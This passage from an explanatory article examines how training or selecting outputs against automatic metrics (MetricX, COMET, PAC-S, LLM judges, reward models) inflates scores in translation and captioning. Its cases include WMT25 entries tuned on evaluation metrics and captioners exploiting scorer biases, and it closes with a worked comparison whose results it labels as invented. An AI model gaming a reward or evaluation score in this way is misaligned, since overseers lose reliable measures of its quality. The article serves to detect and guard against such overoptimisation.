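Kovacs and colleagues note that MetricX compares a candidate only with the other candidates, without using the source text, so a fluent mistake that appears in many of the 128 samples looks like a consensus. Their result differs from those of earlier studies, including the one by Freitag and colleagues in which translators preferred the translations selected with BLEURT. They suggest this is because older translation models produced clumsy text, so selecting for fluency helped. Gemini's greedy output was already fluent, so selection had less to improve and its errors mattered more.

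Combining metrics did help. The best method ranked the 128 candidates by each of a dozen metrics, both learned and overlap-based, and kept the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in these translations than in the greedy ones. The method improves translation, but the dozen metrics it uses can no longer serve as held-out scorers.

The study covers only one translation model, and only one person rated each translation, so the consistency of the ratings can't be checked. The team also measured how well the metrics' scores tracked the raters' penalties among the translations that people had rated. On the scale used earlier for captions, where 100 is perfect agreement, XCOMET-XL reached 34 for Chinese to English and 13 for English to German, while MetricX reached 25 and 7. Low figures are partly to be expected, because most of the candidates were good and differed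 only slightly. But comparing two strong systems also requires a metric to detect small differences between good outputs.

### Numbers and names in COMET

Using a metric to select outputs can also reveal faults that the usual tests miss. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) translated between English and German, used COMET to choose among 100 candidate translations of each sentence, and then read the results. They noticed wrong numbers and misspelt names. One chosen translation said that a musician left a band in 1980, although the original said 1970 and most of the 100 candidates had the correct year.

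Counting the errors confirmed the impression. Excluding false alarms, 4.4% of numbers were wrong when outputs were chosen using BLEU, 4.6% with a version of chrF, 7.2% with a 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version.

They measured the blind spot directly by making small changes to correct translations and recording how far the 2020 version's score fell. In German-to-English translations, replacing one digit of a number lowered the score by 0.024 points on average, while replacing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270. The metric penalised a typing error about eleven times as heavily as a wrong number. Using human references instead of the sampled translations made all the penalties larger but left their order the same, so poor references were not the cause.

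COMET had done well on an earlier test of number errors, where it usually scored a correct translation higher than a copy with swapped numbers. Both findings can be true, because even a tiny penalty decides the comparison when two translations differ only in a number. Real candidates differ in many ways, so a slightly smoother phrase outweighs that penalty. A scorer can therefore pass a test on isolated errors and still select outputs with many such errors.

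Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 artificial examples of wrong numbers and names, roughly a tenth of its training data. The retrained version chose fewer wrong numbers than the original, but still more than BLEU did. Its correlation with human judgements of whole translation systems stayed within 0.006 of the original's, so that standard check would not have distinguished the faulty metric from the partly repaired one.

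### Tuned systems at the WMT shared task

WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, ran into the same problem in its 2025 public competition. The organisers first ranked the entries automatically by averaging five scores, two from prompted judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three from learned metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for the same metrics. Averaging was meant to reduce the effect of this, but the learned metrics correlate strongly with each other, and some teams had also used the judges' prompt as a training reward.

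One entry, the 7-billion-parameter Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first under automatic scoring in all but one language pair, but human ratings put it lower in most of them. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and the human ranking includes translations by professionals. A range of ranks means the ratings can't separate the systems in it.

| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, automatic rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human rating |
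|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, the final report by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), suggests that the system's training may explain the gap. Its developers had used GRPO with two rewards that closely resembled evaluation scores. One was XCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of a metric in the automatic ranking. The other was a score from DeepSeek V3, a different language model from the judges, given the same prompt.

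The Arabic result probably has another cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which some metrics can't detect, and systems with no known tuning scored just as badly. The other rows are more informative. Automatic scores exaggerated Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead, but it was still a good system. It was the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs, and raters put it above Gemini for Chinese.

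The results also include something close to a before-and-after comparison. One team entered CommandA-WMT, a version of the language model Command A tuned on preferences and combined with minimum Bayes risk decoding, and the organisers also tested the ordinary Command A. In all eight language pairs where people rated both, the tuned version placed higher in the automatic ranking. People rated it higher in six, though clearly so in only three, and rated it clearly lower in the other two, Egyptian Arabic and Czech to German. Optimisation seems to have brought real improvements in some languages, but where it had failed could not be seen from the automatic scores.

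Distorted scores also affected which systems people rated. Sixty systems took part, but the organisers could collect human ratings for only about 18 per language pair, which they chose largely by automatic ranking. A system tuned on the metrics could therefore take a place from a better one, and for every system left out, the automatic rank was the official result.

The organisers changed the rules for 2026. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate all systems, with no automatic selection beforehand. The conference's own description (WMT, 2026) makes an exception for obviously broken entries and allows the organisers to drop the weakest large or closed systems if too many enter. It also says that the organisers will not publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

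### Which captioning scores are independent

Captioning has fewer controlled comparisons than translation, but its metrics are similarly related, since CLIPScore, RefCLIPScore, PAC-S and Polos all rely on versions of CLIP. In Moratelli and colleagues' experiments, self-critical training on CLIPScore ruined the captions, yet PAC-S rose from 0.830 to 0.846. A researcher who trained on CLIPScore and checked the result with PAC-S would have reported that the captions had improved. Held-out image scorers similarly gave higher scores to the oversaturated images in Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 experiment.

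CIDEr, which doesn't use CLIP, fell to 1.1, revealing the damage to the captions. But it can also score captions too low, as chrF did with translations, because it penalises true details that the human captions omit. A fall that large is a strong warning, while a moderate one, such as the fall to 84.8 after direct CLIP-based optimisation on PAC-S, is ambiguous until someone reads the captions. Not every overlap metric gives a warning, since METEOR hardly moved in the Cobra Effect study.

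The same question applies to prompted judges, but it is harder to spot because two judges with different names can share training data, a developer or a prompt, as the WMT case shows. In the RubiCap experiments, GPT-5 helped supply the training criteria, and GPT-4.1 later compared the captions. Both models come from the same company, so the captioner may have learned to include what that family of models tends to pick out. RubiCap's blind human study makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. CapRL's main test is even closer to its reward, since in both a text-only model answers questions from the caption.

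A judge's agreement with people on captions from models that never trained on a judge doesn't establish how it will treat captions from models that did. For example, a validation set with no self-praising captions could not have shown that Qwen2.5-VL-7B would give such captions high marks.

### Testing a scorer before relying on it

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of good and bad outputs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked whether that accuracy predicts what happens after optimisation. They tested 14 openly available reward models on school mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of preference.

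For each one, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and fitted the curves that Gao and colleagues had used, one for the proxy score and one for true quality. They then calculated a degree of overoptimisation:

degree = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve

A degree of 0 means that the proxy score and true quality rise together. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, as before. If true quality is d × (1 − 0.2d) and the proxy score is d × (1 − 0.1d), the degree is about 0.24 by the time d reaches 2.4, which is roughly its value with 1,024 samples. Reward models with a lower degree produced better results on new problems, both in best-of-64 selection and in training with PPO.

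Measuring the degree of overoptimisation takes more than 500,000 runs of the reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that predicts it with less computation. They tried 16 designs. The table shows the share of the variation in overoptimisation that six of them explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), with two different models writing the solutions.

| What the reward model has to tell apart | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
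|---|---|---|
| A human solution and a wrong one from an early GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The human solution rewritten by GPT-4o, and the same wrong one | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Three styles of one right and one wrong GPT-4o solution, averaged over all pairs (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| The rewritten solution and a wrong one from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| The rewritten solution and nine wrong ones from random models; it must beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
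| Three right and three wrong solutions from random models; every right one must beat every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design predicts almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass by recognising style, even if it couldn't assess the mathematics. Rewriting the human solution made this shortcut less effective. Drawing the wrong solutions from many models helped much more, probably because a generator being optimised makes many kinds of mistake.

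Requiring the right answer to beat several wrong ones also makes the test more like best-of-n, where a single overrated output is enough to spoil the result. Suppose one reward model ranks a right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and another does so 98% of the time. With nine wrong answers and independent errors, the first ranks the right answer above all nine only 39% of the time and the second 83%, a much larger gap than on single pairs.

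The benchmark design that best predicted overoptimisation was not the best at predicting PPO results, for which designs that averaged over all the pairs did better than all-or-nothing ones. One design explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results, while another that tracked overoptimisation very closely explained 74%. The team sees this as a case of Goodhart's law and advises against tuning a benchmark until it predicts the degree of overoptimisation perfectly.

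With only 14 reward models, differences of a few points between designs mean little, but the gap between 0.03 and 0.94 is too large to dismiss. It is less certain whether the gap would carry over to captions. In smaller tests with nine reward models, the new design predicted best-of-16 results for code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. Its advantage was less reliable for safety, where another language model had to judge the answers.

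Many tests of captioning metrics resemble the designs that failed. They pair a good caption with one written for another picture, or a human caption with a faulty machine one. A scorer can pass the first kind by detecting the main subject and the second by recognising human style. A harder test would pair one accurate caption per image with several faulty ones of similar length from different captioners, including some trained with a scorer as the reward. The accurate caption should sometimes be machine-written.

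### A worked comparison of two captioners

Suppose captioner A was trained only to predict human captions, and captioner B is the same model after further training to raise its PAC-S score. The developer wants to know whether the extra training improved the captions.

The developer first lists every scorer that influenced either captioner, with its exact version and underlying model. For B, this includes the training reward and any metric used to decide when to stop training, select among several outputs or filter the training captions. Here PAC-S supplied the reward, so its scores measure how well training optimised that reward, and the other scores based on CLIP can't count as independent.

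Next, the developer chooses held-out scorers before looking at any results. One could be a text-only model that reads each caption and answers questions people have written about the image. Another could be a vision-language judge from a model family not used in the training. Neither scorer may influence which version of B goes into the comparison, because it would then be a selection score too.

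Each held-out scorer then has to pass a test on captions like B's. For each of 200 images, the developer collects one accurate caption and several faulty ones, some of them from versions of B at different stages of training. In a second test, which follows the COMET study, the developer changes a number or a colour in good captions and compares the drop in score with the drop from a harmless change of wording. If changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" lowers the score less than changing "couch" to "sofa", the scorer shouldn't decide a comparison that depends on accuracy.

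Human ratings are the main evidence. The developer draws 500 images at random, and one rater per image sees both captions, unlabelled and in random order. Raters answer separate questions about detail, truth and writing before giving an overall preference, since the translation results show that an optimised system can improve on one of these and get worse on another. All the raters also judge the same 50 extra pairs, to measure how far they agree. Agreement is not safe to assume, since the correlation between annotators on such shared tasks at WMT in 2025 ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 depending on the language.

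WMT saved money by rating texts on which the systems' translations differed most. A developer comparing captioners could likewise choose the images whose captions differ most, but the win rate would then apply only to images like those. A random sample of images avoids this problem, and identical captions can count as ties.

These are invented results for such a comparison, with ties counted as half:

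| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| PAC-S prefers B | 84% of images |
| Question-answering scorer prefers B | 60% |
| People find B more detailed | 59% |
| People find B more truthful | 49% |
| People find B better written | 41% |
| People prefer B overall | 51% |
| Average length | A 11 words, B 15 words |
| Repeated words per caption | A 1.5, B 3.0 |

With 500 images, each human percentage has a standard error of about two points. B is clearly more detailed and worse written, but the results don't establish which captioner people prefer overall. The question-answering scorer matches human judgments of detail but doesn't measure writing quality, because a model can still find answers in a repetitive caption.

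The pairs that people called equal measure bias directly. An unbiased scorer would score each captioner higher about equally often in these pairs. If there are 150 of them and PAC-S scores B's caption higher in 120, it is biased towards B's captions.

The last two rows of the table suggest where that bias comes from. To test this, the developer can delete the repeated words from 100 of B's captions, without removing any information, and score them again. If PAC-S falls, it was rewarding the repetition. CIDEr fell in a similar test, when Guo and colleagues deleted the meaningless endings from their captions. To check the effect of length, the developer can recalculate the human preferences using only pairs whose captions differ by no more than two words. If B's advantage in detail disappears, it came with the extra words, which may still be worth having if they are true.

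From these results, the developer can report that training on PAC-S added detail but made the writing worse, not that B is the better captioner. Detecting a real overall preference of 53% would take about 2,200 comparisons, so the evaluation could have missed a small improvement.
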